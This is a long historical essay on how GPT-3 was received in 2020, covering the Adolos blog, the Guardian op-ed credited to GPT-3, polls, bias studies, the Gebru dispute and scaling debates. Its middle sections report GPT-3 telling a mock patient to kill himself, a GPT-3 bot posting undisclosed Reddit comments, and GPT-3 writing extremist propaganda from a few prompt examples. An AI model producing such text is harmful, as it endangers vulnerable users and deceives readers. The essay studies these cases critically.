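When Porr revealed what he had done, he reported more than 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers in two weeks. TechTalks gave the period as one week, but two weeks fits the dates better. TechTalks placed the popular post in mid-July, and the archive of the blog, which Porr later renamed *Nothing but Words* (2020), shows self-help posts continuing until 1 August. Porr also said that only one person had noticed, but corrected himself a few paragraphs later. One person had contacted him to ask, and a few commenters on Hacker News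 had also guessed. Other users voted their comments down, and one told a suspicious commenter that accusing an author of writing like GPT-3 was hitting below the belt.

Several technology outlets called Adolos a "fake blog" in their headlines and treated the numbers as proof that GPT-3 had fooled thousands of people. TechTalks was unconvinced. It found that only one of 22 comment threads on Hacker News endorsed the article's points. Most of the others were about people's own struggles with productivity, and some debated the title, which Porr had written himself. His other posts got very few shares. Visitors might also have clicked, disliked the writing and left without commenting.

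TechTalks suspected more human help than Porr had admitted, because one post referred to the blog's own history, information GPT-3 could not have had on its own. But Porr might have mentioned the blog in his introduction, and GPT-3 would then have continued writing about it. Settling the matter would have required his exact introductions and settings, along with access to the API.

Even with full disclosure, the experiment had no control. Porr could have written each title and introduction, had GPT-3 and a human blogger each write a continuation, and shown each visitor one version at random. Comparing how long visitors stayed and how many subscribed would have shown whether GPT-3's text did worse. About 0.2% of visitors subscribed, but nobody knows whether a human-written version would have done better. OpenAI's quiz with real and generated news articles is much stronger evidence that people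 could not tell the difference.

Porr showed that a machine-written article could reach the top of a site full of programmers, who were among the people most likely to have heard of GPT-3, and that most of the discussion would be about productivity. The genre may explain this as much as the model does. On the Mac forum, one reader joked about being judged by machine learning, then complained that the "gibberish" was not so different from the latest productivity YouTuber. TechTalks, however, wrote that coverage of the blog had revived worries about floods of fake news, robots deceiving humans and lost jobs.

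### How far the demonstrations travelled

In July the audience was mostly people who worked in technology or followed it closely. Rao noticed that most of the early videos came from alumni of Y Combinator, a programme that funds startups. Investors helped to spread them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz devoted an episode of its news podcast to GPT-3 (Chen and Chokshi's *16 Minutes on the News #37*, 2020), and the episode's notes compared some of the experiments to "TikTok videos for nerds". Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder, tweeted: "Hackers are fascinated by GPT-3. To everyone else it seems a toy." He was hinting that everyone else would turn out to be wrong, which he may have hoped as an investor in startups. He offered no evidence that other people saw it as a toy.

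Some people outside the industry came across GPT-3 that month. On 15 July members of MetaFilter, a general-interest discussion site, discussed it in a thread called *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020). One wondered whether students could use it to write papers good enough for a B- or a C, but also spotted technical errors in GPT-3's account of how it worked, which suggests more than a layman's knowledge. On 24 July ZME Science (2020), a popular-science site, called the results "crazy good". Its opening example was a sentence GPT-3 had written, "Music is the most advanced form of mathematics". The testers also included artists. One of them, Mario Klingemann, gave GPT-3 a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and received a story about Londoners' obsession with Twitter.

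None of this shows how many people outside technology were paying attention. Points on Hacker News measure enthusiasm among its own users, and a MetaFilter thread shows only that the news had reached that site. The best evidence of a wider audience is Dale's observation that GPT-3 made mainstream headlines and attracted far more interest than technical advances in language processing normally do. But he was looking back on all of 2020, including the newspaper coverage in September, so his remark does not show that the July demonstrations reached the general public.

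## The Guardian article credited to GPT-3

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" and named GPT-3 as its author. The narrator, a self-described robot, tries to persuade readers that AI will not wipe them out. The July demonstrations had featured code, jokes and self-help advice, but this article discussed human extinction in a national newspaper.

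### How the editors made it

Amana Fontanella-Khan, opinion editor at Guardian US, had the idea for the article after reading a bedtime story written by AI. She worked with Liam Porr, the Berkeley student behind the Adolos blog, who ran the model, according to *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, an article in the trade publication Press Gazette (Tobitt, 2020).

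The prompt contained an introduction that began "I am not a human. I am Artificial Intelligence." Its AI narrator acknowledged that many people saw AI as a threat, cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could "spell the end of the human race", and promised to convince the reader not to worry. The prompt also contained an instruction to write a newspaper opinion piece of around 500 words in simple language, focusing on "why humans have nothing to fear from AI."

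Porr generated eight essays. Fontanella-Khan took the parts she found most thought-provoking and combined them into one article of just over 1,100 words. A note at the bottom of the page included most of the prompt and disclosed that there had been eight outputs and that the editors had cut some lines and paragraphs and moved others.

Nobody outside the project could tell how much of GPT-3's text the Guardian's editors had discarded. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here’s why* (2020) assumed eight essays of 500 words each, which would mean that just over a quarter of the text was published. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a privacy group in New York, wrote that the editors had discarded nearly 90% in *A human wrote this article. You shouldn’t be scared of GPT-3*, a reply that the Guardian ran the same week. He did not explain the figure, and he may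 have meant seven essays out of eight. TechTalks' total is no more certain, because GPT-3 had not kept to the word limit.

### What the prompt had already settled

*How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, by the argumentation scholars Hinton and Wagemans, reproduces a longer prompt than the one in the editors' note. In two additional sentences, the prompt stated that AI would benefit humanity by making people's lives easier and safer, and gave the example of self-driving cars, which would make fewer errors than human drivers. The Guardian had therefore given GPT-3 a reason and an example as well as a conclusion. In the published article, the narrator promises that robots will "make your lives safer and easier".

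Some of the article came directly from the prompt. Nerdist's *Cutting-Edge AI Writes Essay Convincing Us It’s Harmless* quoted six sentences to show how well GPT-3 could imitate human language. Four of them, from Hawking's warning to "Believe me", came word for word from the introduction that people had written for GPT-3. Fox News quoted the same introduction from the editors' note and, a few lines later, credited GPT-3 with two of its sentences, "Artificial intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me."

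GPT-3's own additions to the essay were odder. The narrator says it has no interest in power, partly because seeking it is "quite tiring", and wants people to give robots rights. It wrongly traces the word "robot" to Greek rather than Czech. It ends by adding "So can I" to a quote from Gandhi about how a small group of determined people can change history.

Hinton and Wagemans found an argument in nine of the article's 17 paragraphs. They examined five of these closely and accepted one. In the first, the narrator argues that humans do not have to worry about fighting AI "because they have nothing to fear", which is circular. In another, the narrator cites a compliment from an unnamed American reader to support its contribution to the debate about AI. They accepted the argument that the narrator is a servant of humans because it does only what humans program it to do. This offers little reassurance,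 since some humans might program it to harm others. Hinton and Wagemans concluded that GPT-3 could use familiar forms of argument but that the results were unlikely to persuade anyone.

### The sentence about destroying humankind

The most alarming sentence in the article is "I know that I will not be able to avoid destroying humankind." The narrator explains that humans will program it to pursue "misguided human goals" and that their mistakes may cause it to inflict casualties. Elsewhere it says that it has no desire to wipe out humans, would resist an order to do so and would happily sacrifice itself for them. Nerdist called the sentence an "error in reasoning" in an otherwise nearly flawless essay.

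GPT-3 wrote the article by continuing a text in which an AI discusses the end of the human race, so the article is not a confession either. People have written reassurances on that subject, prophecies of doom, and arguments that a machine could do terrible harm while pursuing badly chosen goals. Any of these could plausibly follow the Guardian's introduction. Porr told Press Gazette that the model had no opinion of its own, and that if the prompt were about liberal politics, the output would probably mention high taxes.

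The narrator's statements about itself reveal little about GPT-3. For example, it says it uses 0.12% of its "cognitive capacity" and complains that editors have killed its previous op-eds without a clear explanation, but GPT-3 had no memory of a career in journalism. It started each essay afresh from the same prompt and only produced text. An intention to destroy humanity would have to last longer than one essay and affect what the model did. The contradictory passages may not come from the same essay, because the editors had combined several. For the same reasons, the narrator's friendly promises are not evidence that AI is safe.

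Many readers still had the impression of a mind at work. The neuroscientist Guillaume Thierry (2020), in *AI called GPT-3 can write like a human*, argued that people are so used to finding meaning in language that they supply it themselves when they read GPT-3's output. Later language models have disproved his belief that such a program could never reason, but his explanation of the illusion does not depend on that belief.

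Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, thought that the editors were responsible for the article's apparent train of thought, and tried to find where they had joined separate passages. In Mind Matters' *Did GPT-3 Really Write That Guardian Essay Without Human Help?* (2020), he compared the frequencies of letters in neighbouring stretches of text and looked for sudden changes. He found two, which divided the article into a beginning, a middle and an end. This evidence is suggestive at best, because letter frequencies can also change when a writer changes the subject, and Holloway did not run the same test on an unedited GPT-3 essay. The result also suited Mind Matters, which is committed to the view that human intelligence is exceptional.

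### The critics and the Guardian's defence

Criticism began on the day of publication. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the headline credited a robot with the "entire" article, while the human contribution appeared only in the small print. Without the original essays, readers could not tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved more credit, and The Next Web suspected that the editors had removed a lot of incomprehensible text. Martin Robbins, a science writer, compared the editing to pasting together lines from a few dozen spam emails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet". Daniel Leufer, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, called the article "an absolute joke". He wanted to see the eight essays, and thought that splicing them misinformed everyone who did not read to the end.

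Charlie Beckett, who leads a project on AI and journalism at the London School of Economics, was kinder. He told Press Gazette that the article was a reasonable piece of journalism and a good example of what text generators could do under human supervision. But he disliked the "tired cliché of 'scary robots'" in a story about software, and he too wanted to see the raw material. Cahn objected on more basic grounds, calling the op-ed "a human affair from beginning to end" because people had chosen its topic, point of view and purpose, which he considered the essence of authorship.

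Fontanella-Khan replied that she had wanted to show GPT-3's range. Some passages were cheeky and others earnest, and she said a single essay would have hidden that variety, while all eight would have been too much. She added that editors also cut and rearrange human contributors' work. She considered the published piece "representative of what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be". The editors had gone further in their note, claiming that the Guardian could have run any one of the essays whole and that the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds.

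A follow-up article, a step-by-step guide to the editing, answered some of the criticism but weakened the editors' claims. It gave the fuller prompt, printed one of the eight essays in full, and disclosed that GPT-3 had not kept to the word limit and had produced random lists like those found on the internet. Hinton and Wagemans thought that the printed essay could never have passed as a normal opinion piece, and called the editors' claims "somewhat exaggerated". Their claim about editing time has more support. Porr later said that the editors had found the process easier than working with a human writer, or at least comparable. In an explainer from RMIT, an Australian university, a writer who had used GPT-2 to write song lyrics also found the editors' account of the editing plausible.

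Fontanella-Khan could reasonably defend the article as entertainment. Her comparison with ordinary editing was less convincing, because human contributors do not usually submit eight versions for an editor to combine. Readers also wanted to know whether GPT-3 could sustain a coherent argument on its own, and they could not judge that from the published article because the editors had done much of that work.

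The Guardian told its readers that it had used GPT-3. Five years later, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that many newspapers were publishing machine-written text without disclosing it.

### Who read it

By Friday 11 September, three days after publication, people had shared the article more than 46,000 times and it had made the Guardian website's list of ten most-read pieces. By the following Monday, TechTalks reported, the newspaper's own counter had passed 58,000. About four fifths of those shares came in the first three days, so interest was already falling. TechTalks guessed from the share count that the article had probably been viewed hundreds of thousands of times. Readers also left more than 1,000 comments.

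The counter did not record who these people were, but the outlets that picked up the story did not write mainly for technologists. Fox News covered it, and the Washington Examiner's *‘I have no desire to wipe out humans’* reported it as straight news. The Australian youth site Junkee and the men's lifestyle site InsideHook joked about it. In Canada, Masthead's *Are you scared yet, human?* (2020), written for people in the magazine business, said the essay was "lighting up the internet". CBC Radio's Ontario Morning discussed it with Catherine Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University, who found it impressive but thought GPT-3 was "riffing" on existing writing in uncreative ways. A column about it in Gulf News, a daily in the United Arab Emirates, is weaker evidence of general interest because its author, Tommy Weir, ran an AI company.

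The article clearly reached readers beyond technologists, and it is much better evidence of a general audience than any of the July demonstrations. It doesn't show that most people had heard of GPT-3, because Guardian readers are not a cross-section of the public, and someone could share the article for its headline without remembering the model's name. Some of the coverage was also hasty. The Washington Examiner and Masthead both described a 500-word essay, which was the length requested in the instruction, but the article was more than twice as long.

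### Why readers treated it as a curiosity

TechTalks wrote that social media was full of "panic posts" about robots tricking people and AI writing better than humans, but the examples in Junkee's *‘The Guardian’ Published An Op-Ed By An AI* look more like a shared joke. One Twitter user wrote "This robot CLEARLY wants to kill us all", and the poet Omar Sakr responded "Seems legit, thanks robot op-ed!" In *AI-written Guardian Op-Ed*, a thread on the message board The Straight Dope, one participant had a comic song by Flight of the Conchords stuck in their head while reading, and the participants calmly discussed whether GPT-3 could reason and whether it could help a student get a passing grade.

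People who seemed seriously worried were often worried about work. Axios' *Artificial journalism gets a trial run* (2020) treated the article as a step in the automation of newsrooms and did not mention extinction. Cahn described alarm among professional op-ed writers. Laura Smith, deputy editor of California magazine, recalled in 2021 that some readers had been excited and others wary. She had been frightened herself because she wondered how long it would be before a machine made her obsolete.

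These are anecdotes, mostly from journalists looking for entertaining reactions, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of readers felt afraid. Someone who jokes about killer robots may also be a little uneasy. Still, the article is unlikely to have caused widespread fear of extinction, since even writers who wanted to report alarm found mostly jokes, complaints about hype and worries about jobs.

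The reasons can only be guessed at, but the presentation probably mattered most. The headline was teasing, the newspaper had assigned the topic, and a robot that insists it comes in peace is familiar from science fiction. Junkee illustrated its report with a picture from the film *I, Robot*. Readers could enjoy the narrator's menacing remarks as comedy, including the one that humans have enough "blood and gore" to satisfy its curiosity. Dan Robitzki, in *Major Newspaper Publishes Op-Ed Written by GPT-3*, found the number of references to violence "shocking", but he wrote mainly about the editing.

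The pandemic could have kept other people from noticing the article. Those who joked had read and shared it, so failing to notice it can't explain their reaction, but the pandemic may have left them less able to worry about a hypothetical danger.

OpenAI itself had warned about GPT-2 in 2019. In September 2020 the alarming statements came from GPT-3, and the experts who responded mostly explained why nobody should take them seriously. The software engineer Laura Nolan called it irresponsible to print such a piece without making clear that GPT-3 was generating text rather than thinking. Her correction was fair, but it gave readers a good reason to stop thinking about GPT-3, and the harder question of what more capable models might do hardly came up.

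## Who noticed GPT-3 and what they worried about

GPT-3 had little visible effect on the usual measures of public attention to AI, and polls from before ChatGPT show no rise in concern. Those who worried were mostly specialists in extremism, language or AI. They disagreed about what was wrong with GPT-3, and only a small group thought it brought existential risk closer.

### Searches and tweets

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) used a 10% random sample of tweets from May 2020 onwards to count how many people each week posted with the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence. The number stayed level until about December 2022. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. A wave of public interest in July 2020, when the demonstrations spread, or in September, when the Guardian article appeared, should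 have raised both measures.

The hashtags are a narrow measure, since most people who mention AI in a tweet do not add one. Miyazaki and colleagues also collected English-language tweets that named particular systems, excluding retweets and accounts that looked automated. They found 237,190 tweets about GPT-3 between June 2020 and late March 2023, or about 230 a day, including some posted after ChatGPT had drawn attention to related models. Tweets about ChatGPT averaged about 15,000 a day in its first four months.

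GPT-2 had only 30,397 tweets in four years, although the search missed people who wrote its name with a space instead of a hyphen. GPT-3 therefore attracted several times as much discussion on Twitter as GPT-2, which had caused the scare of 2019, but fewer newspapers raised alarm about it.

Google publishes only relative search volumes, so Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, compared AI subjects with more familiar ones. For most of the previous decade, people around the world had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. OpenAI was much more obscure, usually drawing fewer American searches than Blockbuster Video, a defunct video-rental chain, between its founding in December 2015 and the launch of ChatGPT. These figures measure how much attention people paid to AI and OpenAI, but not how worried they were.

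### News coverage

Article counts for GPT-3 are hard to find. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, gathered 24,827 English-language articles about language models going back to 2018, but they chart trends only from November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues describe AI coverage before ChatGPT as already high by historical standards, but their articles begin on 31 May 2022, two years after GPT-3's debut, so their data cannot show whether GPT-3 contributed.

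News coverage and searches are not independent measures of attention. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* shows the two rising almost together after ChatGPT's launch, probably because news stories prompt searches and journalists write about what people are searching for.

AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) has the best evidence of what journalists treated as an ethical problem in 2020. Its analysts searched 60,000 English-language news sources and more than 500,000 blogs for articles that mentioned AI together with a term such as "fairness", "privacy" or "accountability". They found 3,047 articles, and these five topics received the most attention:

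| Topic | Share of articles on AI ethics in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The European Commission's white paper on AI | 5.9% |
| Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru | 3.5% |
| The United Nations' AI ethics committee | 2.7% |
| The Vatican's AI ethics plan | 2.6% |
| IBM's exit from the facial recognition business | 2.5% |

GPT-3 is not on the list, although about 76 articles were enough for fifth place. The search would have missed articles that called GPT-3 astonishing or frightening without using any of the ethical terms. Journalists may therefore have written about GPT-3 fairly often as a marvel, but they seldom wrote about it as an ethical problem.

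In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) tested whether American journalists changed their tone when GPT-3 appeared. Paluch collected 14,752 articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" from 14 outlets and used a program to score how positive or negative their wording was. Tone had no clear trend in the 30 days before GPT-3's release on 28 May 2020, but in the 30 days after, it fell by 0.028 standard deviations a day, a statistically significant change in trend. The overall trend did not change significantly around the release of GPT-1 or ChatGPT. A second score, which compared positive with negative language about the future, did not change reliably around any of the three releases.

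GPT-3 probably did not cause the fall. The 30 days ended in late June, before the July demonstrations, and few people outside the field had heard of the model by then. Articles about police surveillance, which would have contained many negative words, may have been the cause. A police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May, protests followed across the country, and IBM gave up facial recognition in early June. This explanation is a guess, because Paluch did not sort the articles by subject, but the size of the drop also suggests a passing news story. At that rate, tone would fall by more than 0.8 standard deviations in a month, whereas it fell by only 0.031 a year between 2018 and 2024.

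In another study, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020, around GPT-3's debut, to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's summary, *Less hype, more drama*, journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and comparisons with nuclear weapons were common in all three papers. The summary gives no separate result for the GPT-3 period, so most of the nuclear comparisons could date from 2023.

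### Polls

Polls measure concern more directly, but pollsters rarely asked the same question before and after GPT-3. The main exception is the *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) from Lloyd's Register Foundation, which repeated a 2019 question about whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. *General attitudes toward AI*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, covers US opinion in 2018. Pew Research Center later asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned.

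| Survey | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of AI, United States | 2018 | 41% support developing AI, 22% oppose it |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, worldwide | 2019 | 40% mostly help, 30% mostly harm |
| Lloyd's Register Foundation, worldwide | 2021 | 39% mostly help, 28% mostly harm |
| Pew Research Center, United States | 2021 | 37% more concerned, 18% more excited, 45% equally both |
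| Pew Research Center, United States | 2022 | 38% more concerned, 15% more excited, 46% equally both |

The share of people worldwide who expected harm from AI fell by two points between 2019 and 2021, whereas a GPT-3 scare would have raised it. However, the poll was poorly suited to detecting a reaction to GPT-3. Interviewers described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", which was unlikely to make people think of a text generator. In 2021, 30% of respondents had no opinion or did not know, and more than a third had not used the internet in the past month. A small rise in concern among newspaper readers in rich countries could easily have disappeared in the global figure.

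Pew first asked its question in 2021, according to TechSpot, so the results can't show the effect of GPT-3's release in 2020. Concern barely changed between the first reading and the second, which Pew dates to December 2022. That period included the end of the GPT-3 waitlist and the first weeks after ChatGPT's release.

The answers also depend heavily on what pollsters suggest. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists a 2017 poll in which 50% of respondents agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. In the 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, only 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. Many Americans were willing to endorse an alarming statement about AI years before GPT-3, so their agreement in later polls doesn't show that GPT-3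 had frightened them. In a 2020 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, the potential uses of AI that concerned people most were misinformation and automation. GPT-3 could have added to both worries if more people had known about it.

### Propaganda and false text

Misinformation also worried the researchers with early access to GPT-3. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had already studied the misuse of GPT-2 with OpenAI. Their team had to train GPT-2 further on a collection of extremist texts to make it write propaganda for a particular ideology. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), McGuffie and Newhouse reported that GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

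They gave GPT-3 some questions with answers in the voice of a believer in QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and then asked new questions. GPT-3 answered these as a consistent believer would. When given posts in the style of Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum, it wrote more posts in which invented members discussed their ideology. It could also imitate the manifesto of the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and write antisemitic text in Russian.

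McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong, and mainly feared that someone else would build a similar model and release it without any. They had tested whether GPT-3 could produce extremist text, which is easier to establish than whether the text would radicalize anyone. Extremists already had plenty of human-written propaganda, and a recruiter still had to find an audience for it.

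Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology came closer to measuring an effect on readers in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021). They surveyed about 1,700 people and showed some of them short messages that GPT-3 had written about international issues. Respondents who read five messages against sanctions on China were twice as likely to oppose sanctions as those who read none. Humans had chosen the messages from GPT-3's output, though a propagandist could do the same. The survey recorded opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted.

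In October 2020 MIT Technology Review published *A GPT-3 bot posted comments on Reddit for a week and no one noticed*. An account called thegentlemetre had been answering questions on one of the site's most popular forums, sometimes within seconds and at a rate of about one a minute. Its topics included conspiracy theories and suicide. The bot got its text through Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 application, and stopped posting after the developer blocked it. The headline exaggerates a little, since a suspicious reader had worked out the source. The bot did outside the laboratory what critics of GPT-2 had feared, but technology journalists were interested for only a few days.

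False text could be dangerous even without a malicious user. That same month, Nabla, a French healthcare company, tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant in *Doctor GPT-3: hype or reality?* (2020). When a tester posing as a patient asked whether to commit suicide, GPT-3 answered, "I think you should." OpenAI already warned developers against medical uses, and Nabla concluded that GPT-3 was nowhere near ready for them. No real patient was involved, and the rules described earlier made it hard to offer such a product to the public.

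### Bias

The GPT-3 paper contained much of the early evidence of bias. Brown and colleagues tested the model with sentences about 388 occupations and found that, for 83% of them, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. They also found that GPT-3 used words such as "terrorism" more often in connection with Islam than with other religions. GPT-3 had learned which words tend to appear together on the web, and those patterns are affected by people's prejudices.

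During the excitement over GPT-3 in July 2020, Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, called the model unsafe because of its harmful biases. He posted tweets that a GPT-3 application had generated from single words, including "Jews", "black" and "women". These tweets were hand-picked, as were the examples that admirers shared.

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) were more systematic in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3 complete the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions involved violence. The figure was much lower when they named other religious groups. Adding a positive description of Muslims to the prompt reduced the share of violent completions to 20%, still higher than for the other groups. Users could therefore reduce the bias, but only if they knew about it and worded their prompts to counter it.

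### "Stochastic Parrots" and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru

The second-biggest AI ethics story of 2020 grew out of a paper about models like GPT-3. Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. The paper asked whether language models could be too big. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange to leave at a later date. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said the company had fired her.

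Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper did not meet the company's standards because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Karen Hao described the unpublished draft in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), and the final version appeared in March 2021.

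Bender, Gebru and colleagues objected to the race to build larger models on several grounds. Training large models used a lot of energy, and the benefits went mainly to wealthy English speakers while poorer countries would suffer most from climate change. The training text was too large for anyone to examine properly, and its size did not make it representative. For example, OpenAI chose part of GPT-3's training data by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Bender, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to select and document their data carefully, even if that meant smaller models.

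The "stochastic parrot" in the title is a program that combines words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". People naturally assume that fluent text has an author who means something by it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that this assumption makes a language model's output misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. They cited the Middlebury tests as an example of what a malicious user could do.

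The argument about training data has held up better than the others. On energy, the paper repeated an estimate that developing one earlier language model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that this was 88 times too high. They put GPT-3's own training at about 552 tonnes, which is a lot for one program but tiny on a national scale. Dean, a co-author, had an interest in the outcome, but the correction relied on details of the original experiment that outsiders had lacked. The parrot comparison has also become a poor guide to what later models can do.

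The dispute brought criticism of large language models into the general news. But the coverage focused on a prominent Black researcher, her employer and whether companies could be trusted to study their own products, so a reader could follow it closely without learning that GPT-3 existed.

### Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus and his New York University colleague Ernest Davis thought GPT-3's main fault was that it didn't understand what it was writing about. Their article *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), also in MIT Technology Review, reported tests of the model's common sense. Marcus still had no access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a researcher with access, ran the tests for them.

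Marcus and Davis wrote the beginnings of short stories about everyday situations and let GPT-3 continue them. In one, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and cannot smell the mixture because of a cold. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In another, the host of a dinner party needs to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's suit is stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

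Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes in the 157 tests they gave GPT-3. They had looked for problems they expected to be difficult, so this is not an estimate of how often GPT-3 failed in general. They concluded that it had learned how words go together and not how the world works, and that more training data would improve its approximation of language without making it trustworthy.

Defenders of GPT-3 replied that Marcus and Davis had given it stories to continue and then graded the results as answers. In the juice story, for example, a poisoning is a plausible next event even though cranberry and grape juice are harmless, because a writer would rarely mention that a character cannot smell a drink unless something was wrong with it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had experimented with GPT-3 at length, wrote in *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020) that "sampling can prove the presence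 of knowledge but not the absence". A bad output may show only that the prompt did not call for the task.

In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), Arram Sabeti, whose Harry Potter detective story had circulated in July, built on an idea from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. His prompt gave GPT-3 a few examples of an AI answering sensible questions normally and replying "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected many absurd questions of the kind it had answered seriously for Kevin Lacker.

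Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply. They pointed out that users can't know in advance which wording will produce a correct answer, and that someone who keeps changing the prompt until the answer is right must already know the right answer. This was a good argument against relying on GPT-3 in 2020, but a weaker one about what such models could ever learn, because a model that needs the right prompt still has the ability, and developers might find ways to make it reliable.

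In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and added the words "Let's think step by step" before its answers. Its accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase led the model to write out intermediate steps, which became part of the text it was continuing, so it did not have to produce the answer all at once. Newer models do this without a special prompt and handle problems far harder than Marcus and Davis's example of moving a table. Marcus and Davis were right that GPT-3 was unreliable, and later models still sometimes make things up, but the results have gone against their view that this approach could not lead to real reasoning.

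### Those who expected much stronger systems

People already worried about existential risk from AI were less interested in what GPT-3 could do than in how OpenAI had improved on GPT-2, mostly by making the model bigger.

Their main evidence was a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues had described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developers use more parameters, data and computation. Brown and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3 models:

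L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

L is the prediction error and C is the amount of computation used in training. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.048), or about 0.90, a reduction of roughly 10%. That gain is modest, but the trend had held across a huge range of sizes, and GPT-3 had extended it with no sign of a limit.

A small reduction in error can also bring a sudden new ability. When given examples, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was right only about half the time and the smaller ones hardly ever. This would trouble anyone trying to foresee dangerous abilities, because the formula predicts a model's error but not its abilities.

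Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that training on prediction alone could lead to general intelligence if developers made the models large enough. A model can at first reduce its error by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, it can improve only by getting better at the things that determine what comes next in harder passages, such as facts, arguments and people's intentions. Branwen found GPT-3 frightening because it was a simple design, trained only on text for a few million dollars, and "the scaling curves still are not bending".

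In July 2020, Andy Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, a forum used by many people concerned about AI risk. By "overhang" he meant that companies could already afford to build much more powerful AI but had not realised that it would work. He put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million and noted that the largest technology companies could spend hundreds of times as much. If GPT-3 led them to try, progress could be very fast.

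In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020), a forum user called nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2 and that its results on standard tests were underwhelming. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with examples in the prompt. BERT, a 2018 model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. The comparison was a fair way to choose a system for those tasks, but it was less informative about the future, since GPT-3 had received only a handful of examples and no fine-tuning.

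Not everyone who took scaling seriously expected disaster soon. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report that estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her median date for its arrival was around 2050. She brought that date forward to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), published before ChatGPT.

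Other forecasts from those years were also too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's progress on several tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives the actual result as 50.3%, from a much larger language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text.

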